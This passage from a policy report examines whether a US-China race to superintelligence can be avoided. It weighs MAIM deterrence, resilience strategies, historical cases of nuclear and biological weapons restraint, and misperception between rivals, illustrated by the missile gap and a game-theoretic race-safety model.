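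The two kinds of deterrence differ most in who has to strike first. Nuclear deterrence rests on being able to strike back. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts this logic by relying on a constant threat of preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but don't see it as a flaw. They argue that a state that attacks before its rival succeeds doesn't need to be able to retaliate, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their argument answers the objection about retaliation, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both do.

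Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent an attack. Its rivals' threat would stop working when they needed it most.

The threat of sabotage may also be too weak. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it, and a delay would do little to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world. A stronger threat would have to include harm to things other than AI, which would make a wider war more likely. MIRI would prefer earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. These would be easier to monitor but would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

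Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, has since tried to estimate whether MAIM would happen at all:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would take actions that delayed American AI by at least six months.
- If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

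Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgments, and Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat, which suggests 70% may be too high for now.

### Reasons to strike early and to hide

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A simple calculation illustrates the danger. Suppose that a state considers domination by a rival nine times as bad as a conflict, and that sabotage always works. The state should then attack if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the rival is about to succeed, so it would often attack a rival that was not close to success. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 22%. Less reliable sabotage would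 therefore make an early attack less tempting, but it would also make the threat less frightening.

The rival can do the same calculation, so a state that expects an attack may attack first. Both sides also have reasons to work in secret and to spread false information that makes their AI look weaker than it is. Such secrecy and deception make inspections and spying less informative, which increases the uncertainty that made an early attack tempting.

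States that are behind in the race may be the most dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

Defenders of MAIM argue that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers even without it, and that agreed red lines and inspections would reduce them. They are probably right that states would fear one another's projects anyway. But critics doubt that states can agree on red lines and inspections, and a state that prepares for sabotage without such an agreement gives its rivals another reason to strike early.

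### Riding out a rival's lead

Another way to change the comparison is to make a rival's lead less harmful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, so they borrow from the same history as MAIM but take a different lesson from it.

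In the RAND example, resilience would raise B, the payoff to the country that comes second. If B rises from 20 to 60 while A, the payoff to the winner, stays at 100, the gain from joining a race falls from 16 to 8. Because 8 is less than the shared harm of 10, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The stag hunt is fragile, because a country should still race if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to. But if both countries can withstand the other's lead, winning is worth less too. If A falls to 80, that threshold rises to 60%.

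How much resilience can achieve depends on what AI can do to nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon expects nuclear deterrents to survive AGI, because an attacker could never test a plan to destroy all of a country's nuclear forces at once, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. Fearon therefore sees less reason to take extreme measures for fear that China will get AGI first. Mueller points out in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe. Resilience therefore has to be convincing as well as real, because a government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might still attack.

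Mazarr proposes a similar strategy in which the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience gives a country a competitive advantage, because losses from accidents, misuse and disruption reduce its long-term gain from AI.

MAIM and these strategies conflict over whether to protect data centres. MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so that each side can stop the other, whereas Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and defend them so that nobody is tempted to attack. Mueller writes that a state cannot "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". He thinks most protective measures threaten nobody, since they add little offensive power. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that a state would want heavy protection before a bid for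 dominance.

The choice depends largely on how quickly a lead in AI could grow. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so a lagging country would have time to adapt. If a recursion took only months, that country would need its defences in place before it knew which weapons it faced. Resilience against a rival's army would also do little against an AI that had escaped its owner's control. Rideout reduces that danger only indirectly, by making countries less desperate to finish first.

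## Whether earlier weapons were built by everyone who could build them

The argument that a race is inevitable assumes that every actor able to build the capability will decide it has to. Nuclear weapons have not spread that way. Only nine countries have them today, while about two dozen keep some ability to build them as a hedge. The assumption seemed true in 1960, when Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make atomic weapons once it had the physical ability. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, most classified and academic forecasts between 1949 and 1964 also treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable.

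### The atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. The letter ended with signs of German interest (Einstein 1939). Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American research. Roosevelt first responded with a committee and $6,000. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the full industrial effort began two years later, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

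Many of the scientists who joined the Allied bomb project feared that Germany would get the bomb first. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who convinced himself that only an Allied bomb and a threat to retaliate could stop Germany from using one. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb only because of the risk of lacking one, and never thought they should use it, even against Germany.

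Germany was one of the countries best placed to build an atomic bomb, but in June 1942 it decided not to, mainly because of the time and resources required. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay by Haydn Belfield, gives three reasons for the decision. The physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The project would have taken materials and workers from other weapons. And the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere.

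The consequences of American restraint are harder to judge. Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, eight months before Germany decided against pursuing a bomb, so Washington could not have known at the start that there would be no German bomb. After June 1942, stopping would have given Germany no advantage, but the Allies did not know that either. Belfield thinks the scientists' fear may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, since the project took 0.4% of America's national income in its peak year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union caught up in four years, largely by spying on the American project. If nobody had built a bomb until after Stalin's death in 1953, countries might have found it easier to agree on controls. This is speculative, but it suggests that the race against Germany did considerable harm, even though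 Germany was not taking part.

The events of late 1944 are a better test of whether fear of Germany was keeping the project going. *Joseph Rotblat* records that Rotblat had long doubted the Germans could build a bomb first, given how long the Americans were taking, but worried that they might find a shortcut. Towards the end of the year he learned that the Germans had given up long before, and he left for Britain on Christmas Eve. Miller describes him as the only physicist to leave the project on ethical grounds.

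*Rotblat Account* explains why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers, and most scientists were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Many scientists had started because they feared a German bomb, but by the time that fear disappeared, the project had other purposes and a new rival in the Soviet Union.

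The American bomb then gave the Soviet Union a reason to fear being without one. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) quotes Stalin's reported order to his scientists in August 1945: "Provide the bomb—it will remove a great danger from us." The United States soon proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, includes one explanation for the plan's failure, which is that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Andrei Gromyko, a Soviet foreign minister, wrote decades later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. This does not establish whether Stalin wanted the bomb in any case or only because he expected Truman to keep one.

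### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, though its members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on a Soviet pledge. The committee opposed only the hydrogen bomb, and in the same report it called for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and strongly favoured research on "boosting", which uses a small fusion reaction to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient. It also pointed out that nobody could be confident in a hydrogen bomb design without exploding it, which helps explain why Fermi and Rabi, in their minority annex, thought a pledge could work without inspectors.

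The committee's technical forecasts were quite good. It gave a determined American effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, and the first test came after three. The majority wrote in its annex that it was "by no means certain" the Soviets would produce one within a decade, and they took six years. It also argued that American work on the bomb would not deter them.

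Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought that giving it up would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Before he decided to go ahead in January 1950, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one. The question was sensible, but a yes established only that the United States might find itself without a weapon its rival had, not how much harm this would do.

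Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, later tried to estimate that harm in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice and that the Soviet Union had carried on anyway. In that case, the United States would have started a crash programme only after August 1953, when the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion.

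Table 13. York's estimates of when each side would have tested a multi-megaton hydrogen bomb

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| American restraint, most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| American restraint, worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, American restraint would have left the Soviet Union at most about five months ahead. It takes several years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. America also had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, at least about as powerful as the device the Soviets tested in 1953. York concluded that the common belief that restraint would have led to disaster was "almost surely wrong".

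In the most probable case, American restraint would also have slowed the Soviet programme. The American test of 1952 was so powerful that Soviet scientists could tell a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how that design worked. York thought they would probably have needed some years longer without that test. This contradicts the assumption that one side's restraint changes nothing because the other will build at the same pace. York also thought there was a chance, well below 50%, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that they might have agreed to do without the weapon.

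Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was much more pessimistic about Soviet restraint. He judged that Stalin would have exploited any American decision to hold back. Soviet work was under way before Truman's decision. According to *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a history by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), in June 1948 the authorities assigned Sakharov's teacher Igor Tamm to study the weapon. AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* adds that Soviet leaders needed no persuading to build it. Sakharov felt certain that the work was indispensable, and later described his position at the time as practically a mirror image of that of Edward Teller, the American bomb's leading advocate.

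If Sakharov was right that the Soviet Union would have raced whatever America did, the committee's majority was wrong to hope that an American example would limit the arms race, and a pledge of the kind Fermi and Rabi proposed would probably have failed. But York could also be right that America would have lost little by waiting, because his estimates already assume that the Soviets would have gone ahead.

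York had the benefit of hindsight. A 1949 American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date of the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one within months of the report. After that surprise, officials had reason to distrust reassuring estimates. A Soviet scientist might also have found the better design early. York's strongest point is that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate, which did not require a forecast.

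### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stocks and closed the programme. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

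According to Belfield, the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention partly because its officials thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. The Americans did not cheat, so keeping to the treaty would not have left the Soviet Union behind an American programme. The mistake was possible because the convention had no inspections, whereas inspectors visit declared chemical plants under the later Chemical Weapons Convention.

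If fear was the main Soviet motive, this was a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust, and inspections might have prevented the failure. If Soviet leaders mainly wanted to be the only side with the weapons, inspections would also have had to be backed by penalties. Belfield gives fear as only part of the explanation and does not settle which motive was stronger.

The American decision shows that a country can give up a weapon without waiting for proof that its rival has done the same. But the United States gave up little. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out, biological and chemical weapons are unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal to deter an attack. Most members of the General Advisory Committee had likewise argued that existing weapons made the hydrogen bomb unnecessary.

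### The forecast of 1963

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A month earlier, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had given him a secret study naming eight countries that might acquire them by 1973. McNamara expected many more to follow, because the cost of the weapons might fall by a factor of two to five.

Table 14. What happened to the eight countries on McNamara's list

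| Country | Firm protection from a nuclear ally | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China | No | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | No | Secretly built a bomb in 1967 |
| India | No | Tested a device in 1974 |
| South Africa | No | Built six bombs, then gave them up |
| Sweden | No | Worked on a bomb, then stopped |
| Australia | Yes | Considered a bomb but did not build one |
| Japan | Yes | Did not build one |
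| West Germany | Yes | Did not build one |

By 1973, McNamara's date, only two of the eight countries had the bomb, and only four ever built one. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that had the means and motive to follow. In the half-century since, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa no longer has any. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic and security assistance.

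The ability to build nuclear weapons was a poor predictor of which countries would build them. Sagan reported an estimate in 1996 that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme, but most of them have not built any.

### Why most countries abstained

Alliances explain much of the pattern in Table 14. None of the four countries that built the bomb had firm protection from a nuclear power, while three of the four that abstained had it. China was allied with the Soviet Union, but Sagan notes that Moscow was an irresolute ally in the 1950s. In a larger study, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) found that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees of protection decide that the bomb is essential to their security. An ally's promise makes it less risky to lack the bomb, because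 the country can expect the ally to retaliate on its behalf.

Sweden and Switzerland both gave up nuclear weapons without a promise of protection, since neither belonged to NATO. Sweden began its programme in 1945 and almost finished a reactor at Marviken that could have produced both electricity and plutonium for bombs. The government gave up the weapons project in the mid-1960s and cancelled the reactor in 1970 without loading its fuel. Switzerland kept its programme going in some form from 1945 until 1988 and never built a bomb. Both countries may still have expected some benefit from the protection NATO gave their neighbours. Restraint turned out not to harm their security, because nobody attacked either country.

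Sagan calls the explanation based on threats the security model. On this view, states build the bomb when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in another way, so each new nuclear state gives its rivals a reason to follow. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) helps because each state would most like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but will abstain if its neighbours do. States rank these outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint can still last because a state that cheated would not be the only nuclear power for long, and because the treaty gives its neighbours some warning.

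Sagan doubts that security threats explain every case. Scholars often start from a country's decision to build and then look for the threat that "must" have caused it, and leaders have an incentive to say that they acted for national security. Sagan offers two other explanations. In the domestic politics model, scientists, military services and politicians promote the bomb because it brings them money, prestige or votes. In the norms model, states build or abstain because of what they think a respectable modern country does. Sagan compares weapons to national airlines, which some poor countries set up even though the airlines lose money.

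India fits the domestic politics model better than the security model. It fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, so a government thinking only about security should have started a crash programme or sought a promise of protection. India did neither consistently. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri objected to the cost, which officials estimated at $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, replied that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors. Bhabha's successor opposed the project and stopped it.

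Indira Gandhi approved India's 1974 nuclear test with a small circle of scientists and advisers. The defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the test, and nobody asked the military how it would use the weapon. India was in a recession and Gandhi was unpopular, but public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan concedes that this evidence does not prove her motive, since she never explained the decision, but it is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of China.

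President F. W. de Klerk gave one of two competing explanations for South Africa's case. He told parliament in 1993 that the country had built the bomb because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa, especially the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975, and because it could not count on outside help if attacked. By 1989, the Cold War was ending and the parties to the war in Angola had agreed to a ceasefire, so there was no longer much to deter.

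But South Africa's preliminary research had begun in 1971, and the prime minister had approved the construction of explosive devices in 1974, before the Cuban troops arrived. The scientists said the original purpose was peaceful explosions for mining. The first device was too large for an aircraft to carry, which is odd for a weapon meant to deter an invasion. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government burned the programme's records before announcing that the programme had existed. Sagan thinks this strongly suggests that officials feared what a government led by the African National Congress might do with the weapons. On that view, they gave up the bomb because they thought keeping it was riskier than being without it.

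*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* replies to Sagan that security concerns also lie behind domestic politics and norms. That is probably true of many cases, but it makes the security model harder to disprove, because almost every country can point to some threat. Either explanation is a problem for the premise that a race is inevitable, since countries with weak threats or strong allies will abstain if threats decide the matter, and a change of government may be enough to stop a programme if domestic politics does.

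Cost delayed countries more than it stopped them. It was part of Shastri's objection to an Indian bomb and of Germany's 1942 decision not to attempt a full-scale bomb program, but Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb with much smaller economies than most of the countries that chose not to.

Sweden had already given up its weapons project when the NPT opened for signature, so the treaty was not the original reason for its restraint. Asterisk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed outside it at first. The rules became much stronger after India's test, when exporters agreed on controls and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expanded its staff. The United Nations has since authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.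 But the IAEA can inspect only what countries allow it to, and a country that cheats patiently might succeed.

Doubts about the usefulness of nuclear weapons mattered more than their cost. The weapons have little military or political value for most of the NPT's 191 signatories. According to Asterisk, the strongest influence may be the norm against acquiring them, which grew out of the horror at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The treaty helped countries forgo the weapons by letting them show their neighbours that they were not secretly building them. Sagan adds that the norm could not have spread without the support of the most powerful states, which kept their own weapons.

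### How AI compares

States have left other capabilities unbuilt besides nuclear weapons. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, by Matthijs Maas, lists radiological weapons, weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft, along with dozens of cancelled nuclear weapons programmes. Many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable. The list shows that restraint is possible, but many of the technologies on it may not have been very useful.

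These cases are hard to apply to AI mainly because AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a government could give up the hydrogen bomb without giving up anything civilians needed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds it less favourable for cooperation on most of them. Civilian nuclear power and the chemical industry can be at least partly separated from the weapons, but there is no clear line between civilian and dangerous AI, since a civilian system could itself be the danger if people lose control of it.

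A narrower limit would be closer to the historical cases. The General Advisory Committee wanted to forgo one weapon while improving the others, and a ban on superintelligence could likewise leave most AI unrestricted. But the committee knew what it wanted to prohibit, whereas Asterisk points out that there is not yet a consensus on which AI activities are unsafe.

Nuclear weapons have a physical bottleneck that makes them easier to monitor, and AI partly shares this advantage. Bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors know which plants to watch. The most advanced AI needs data centres full of chips, which outsiders can see even if they can't tell what the chips are used for. But a hydrogen bomb had to explode before its builders could trust it, whereas developers can test an AI model without anyone outside the building noticing.

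In AI, stigma has so far worked against restraint. Acquiring nuclear weapons became shameful only after people had seen what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, leading AI development brings prestige, so restraint can look like weakness. India's nuclear test also brought prestige, and about 90% of the Indians who knew of it told pollsters they were proud. Like Bhabha's commission, AI companies advise governments on a technology from which they stand to gain, but they are private businesses, and most of their income does not depend on persuading a head of government.

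AI also leaves less time for rules to improve. Nuclear controls took about three decades, and several alarming discoveries, to become strong. Asterisk therefore advises against despair if the first AI rules are weak. That is reasonable if early accidents are survivable and development is slow enough for governments to respond. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that AGI will probably follow the path of other information technologies rather than nuclear weapons, so the record of controlling those technologies may be a better guide.

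Alliances could keep many countries out of an AI race. A country that trusts the United States to share the benefits of AI and protect it from an enemy's AI has less reason to build its own, just as Japan and West Germany had less reason to build a bomb under American protection. But the leading rivals have no stronger ally to protect them. The measures that limited the number of nuclear states did much less to limit the arsenals of the two superpowers, which still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Hatz cites an argument that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. The United States and China do not yet have a comparable understanding about AI.

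For those two countries, the hydrogen bomb is a closer precedent than Sweden. York concluded that America could have waited because its existing atomic bombs would have deterred an attack whichever side tested a hydrogen bomb first. The same reasoning would apply to AI if nuclear deterrents survive it, as James Fearon expects. But if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a country that waited would have no comparable deterrent.

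## Whether rivals judge each other's intentions correctly

In a stag hunt, each side holds back only if it expects the other to hold back too, so a false belief that the rival is racing is enough to start a race. In the earlier example, racing was the better choice for an actor that thought its rival was more than 29% likely to race. If the rival's true chance of racing is 10%, an actor that knows this holds back, but one that puts the chance at 40% races. That gives the rival good reason to race as well, so the actor may never find out that its estimate was wrong.

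Mistaken trust is also dangerous, because an actor that trusts a racing rival ends up being the only one to hold back, which is its worst outcome. Since neither suspicion nor trust is a safe default, a government needs some way to tell a frightened rival from an aggressive one.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis contrasted two models of how states come into conflict. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each arms against the other and takes the other's arms as a sign of hostility. This misreading worsens the security dilemma. Threats confirm the other side's fears, while concessions can calm them. In the deterrence model, one side wants more than it admits and will take what it can get at little risk. It treats concessions as weakness, and only the prospect of firm resistance stops it. So a policy that prevents a conflict under one model can cause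 it under the other.

States have misjudged their rivals' intentions. Jervis (1988) writes in *War and Misperception* that the appeasers of the 1930s completely misread Hitler, while their opponents failed to see that nobody could stop him without a war. Before 1914, British officials disagreed about whether Germany was an aggressor. Eyre Crowe set out one view in a memorandum, and Thomas Sanderson rebutted it. More than seventy years later, Jervis thought it was still uncertain whether British policy had been based on the right answer.

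Jervis also gives a reason why a government might miss a spiral. When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually decide that they misread its motives, and seldom consider that they may have misread its situation. A government that sees its rival start a large AI project will tend to ask what the rival wants to do with it, and may overlook what the rival has seen the government's own companies doing.

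A handout from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare suggests asking whether the rival has large undeclared aims. An aggressor usually knows it is one and assumes others know too, so it takes any concession as a sign of weakness. But some aggressors don't see themselves that way. The handout gives the example of Kaiser Wilhelm II's Germany, which it says forgot each act of aggression as soon as it was over. Concessions may be safer with such a state, which presumably sees resistance as an unprovoked threat.

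Building a dangerous capability is poor evidence of a rival's intentions, because frightened and aggressive states are both likely to build it. Suppose an official thinks a rival is equally likely to be frightened or aggressive, and that an aggressive state would certainly build the capability while a frightened one would build it 90% of the time. If the rival builds it, the official should raise the estimated probability that the rival is aggressive from 50% to only about 53%.

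The official would learn more from the rival's response to a brief pause. If a frightened rival would pause too 60% of the time and an aggressive one only 10% of the time, a matching pause should lower the official's estimate that the rival is aggressive to 14%, and a refusal should raise it to 69%. A refusal is weaker evidence than a matching pause because a frightened rival may suspect a trick or take too long to decide. Willingness to accept inspections is also evidence that a state is frightened rather than aggressive, though a frightened state may refuse them to protect its military secrets. Jervis warns that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even after the event, with all its records open.

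### The perceptual dilemma

In the usual model of the nuclear arms race, the prisoner's dilemma, each superpower most wanted to arm while the other disarmed. The psychologist Scott Plous argued in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993) that a "perceptual dilemma" by then described the race better. In this dilemma, each side likes mutual arms reductions best and wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, but thinks the other would most like to arm alone.

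Both sides therefore most prefer to disarm together and least prefer to disarm alone, as in a stag hunt, but each believes that its rival has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States believes this about the Soviet Union, it expects the Soviet Union to arm whatever the United States does, so it arms to avoid being the only one to disarm. The Soviet Union reasons the same way, and both arm although both would have preferred to disarm together.

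In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), Plous surveyed the US Senate and a group standing in for Soviet political elites, and reviewed both countries' political declarations. He concluded that the two sides perceived the payoffs differently and that both were wrong. His 1993 article added a survey of members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, who estimated how American and Soviet leaders ranked the outcomes.

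These surveys are weaker evidence than a poll of the two governments would be. Senators have a reason to tell a researcher that they would rather disarm, and stand-ins for Soviet officials may not have thought as the officials did. The Australian and Israeli answers show how outside politicians saw the superpowers, not what the superpowers wanted. Plous also accepted that both sides' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. He claimed that the race had become a misunderstanding, but it may have begun as a real conflict of interest.

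He recommended a clear series of small disarmament steps with a time limit. The steps let a side show that it prefers mutual restraint, and the time limit restricts its losses if the other side does not respond. A second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), reports an experiment that put some people in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma. Disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma. Keeping to the status quo sustained competition in both. If governments respond as these subjects did, an initiative is most useful when the rival is frightened, and the rival's response is also evidence of whether it is frightened.

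### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and two months later it launched Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, though the United States in fact had more. The United States began or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the CIA.

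American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force because Soviet secrecy was effective, few spies were well placed, and some of the analysis was biased. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also encouraged the mistake by saying that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", which he later acknowledged was a bluff.

Estimates of Soviet missile strength still differed widely four years after the first test. On 6 September 1961, American agencies' estimates of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that summer ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a document in the State Department archives. Later that month, new intelligence led the agencies to estimate 10 to 25, as reported in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50. Emery-Xu and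 colleagues report that the Soviet Union actually had four missiles when the United States had 40.

The missile gap is a clear case of a false belief that sped up an arms race, but the Americans were more wrong about Soviet capability than about Soviet aims. In the September estimate, American intelligence still concluded that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. They had built few because their first missile was cumbersome and they were waiting for a better one. The spiral model, in which each side would like the other to know that it is harmless, only partly fits this case, because Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was. His boasts helped bring about a larger American force.

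The United States also kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, and it had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. Fear of a Soviet lead can explain why the programmes started in a hurry, but not why they continued on that scale.

### When knowing a rival's capability lowers the danger

Better intelligence would have reassured the United States in 1958, but it can also reveal that a rival is close behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues worked out when each effect is stronger. A country's score is its capability minus its safety level, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but luck also affects who wins. A country whose score is d points ahead of its rival's wins with probability

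1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 2, a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time, so giving up a little safety gains almost nothing. If m is 20, the same lead wins 88% of the time.

Table 15 applies their equations to two countries that know each other's capability and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Table 15. Chance that the winner causes a disaster when both capabilities are public

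| Gap in capability | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 58% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% |

Two equal countries each choose a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1, so they take no risks when m is 2 or less but choose a safety level of only 0.2 when m is 10. Revealing capabilities therefore lowers the danger if they turn out to be far apart and raises it if they turn out to be close.

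Under secrecy, where each country knows only its own capability, weak countries cut corners but seldom win when m is very high, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. As m falls and luck matters more, they win more often. Public knowledge becomes safer, because a small lead in a close race adds less to a country's chance of winning. In the main example in Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. Knowing nobody's capability, including one's own, is never more dangerous than secrecy.

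Three other results bear on how much countries should fear one another:

- In a decisive race, even mild hostility can be enough to make the danger very high.
- A country that cares less about disasters takes more risks, and its rivals respond by giving up some of their own safety. A democracy that wrongly believed an autocracy was careless would therefore make the race more dangerous for no reason.
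- Countries take fewer precautions if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. When hostility is 0.9, nobody knows anyone's capability and both sides' safety counts equally, each side's safety level can be 45% lower than when only the winner's safety counts.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. They treat the missile gap as a secret race in which one side thought it was far behind, and the space race as a close public race. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, so its rivals did not know they were behind and did not start programmes in response. The NPT is their example of a wide public gap, in which states such as Argentina and Brazil could see that racing would be futile.

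These cases fit the model only loosely. In its secret races, countries know their own strength and have correct general expectations about others, whereas the Americans' estimate in 1958 was badly wrong. The model also assumes that both countries are already racing. It can show whether a country should reveal how capable it is, but not what would happen if a rival learned that the country was not trying to win.

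For AI, the results suggest that openness is safest early on, when progress is uncertain, and becomes risky near the end, when a small lead may decide the race. The danger depends on how decisive countries believe the race to be, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could make countries take risks that the real state of the technology did not justify.

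### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a broader version of this warning in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that describing AI development as a race can itself make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. In a stag hunt, such talk makes each side think the other is more likely to be racing. It can also make winning look more valuable, which could turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

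The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the race to AGI between the United States and China a "self-fulfilling prophecy" driven by each side's fear of what the other could do if it built AGI first. Early proposals to control AI through computing power aimed to prevent misuse by anyone, but American policy came to focus on China. In October 2022 the United States introduced sweeping controls on chip exports, and in April 2025 it banned sales of a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. China restricted exports of critical minerals, and Huawei worked to build a domestic supply chain for advanced AI chips.

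The sequence of American controls and Chinese chipmaking looks like a spiral, and officials on both sides could describe their own part in it as defensive. It is good evidence that the controls provoked a Chinese response, but much weaker evidence that they created a Chinese race to AGI. A Chinese company that cannot reliably buy American chips has a commercial reason to replace them, even if it has no interest in AGI.

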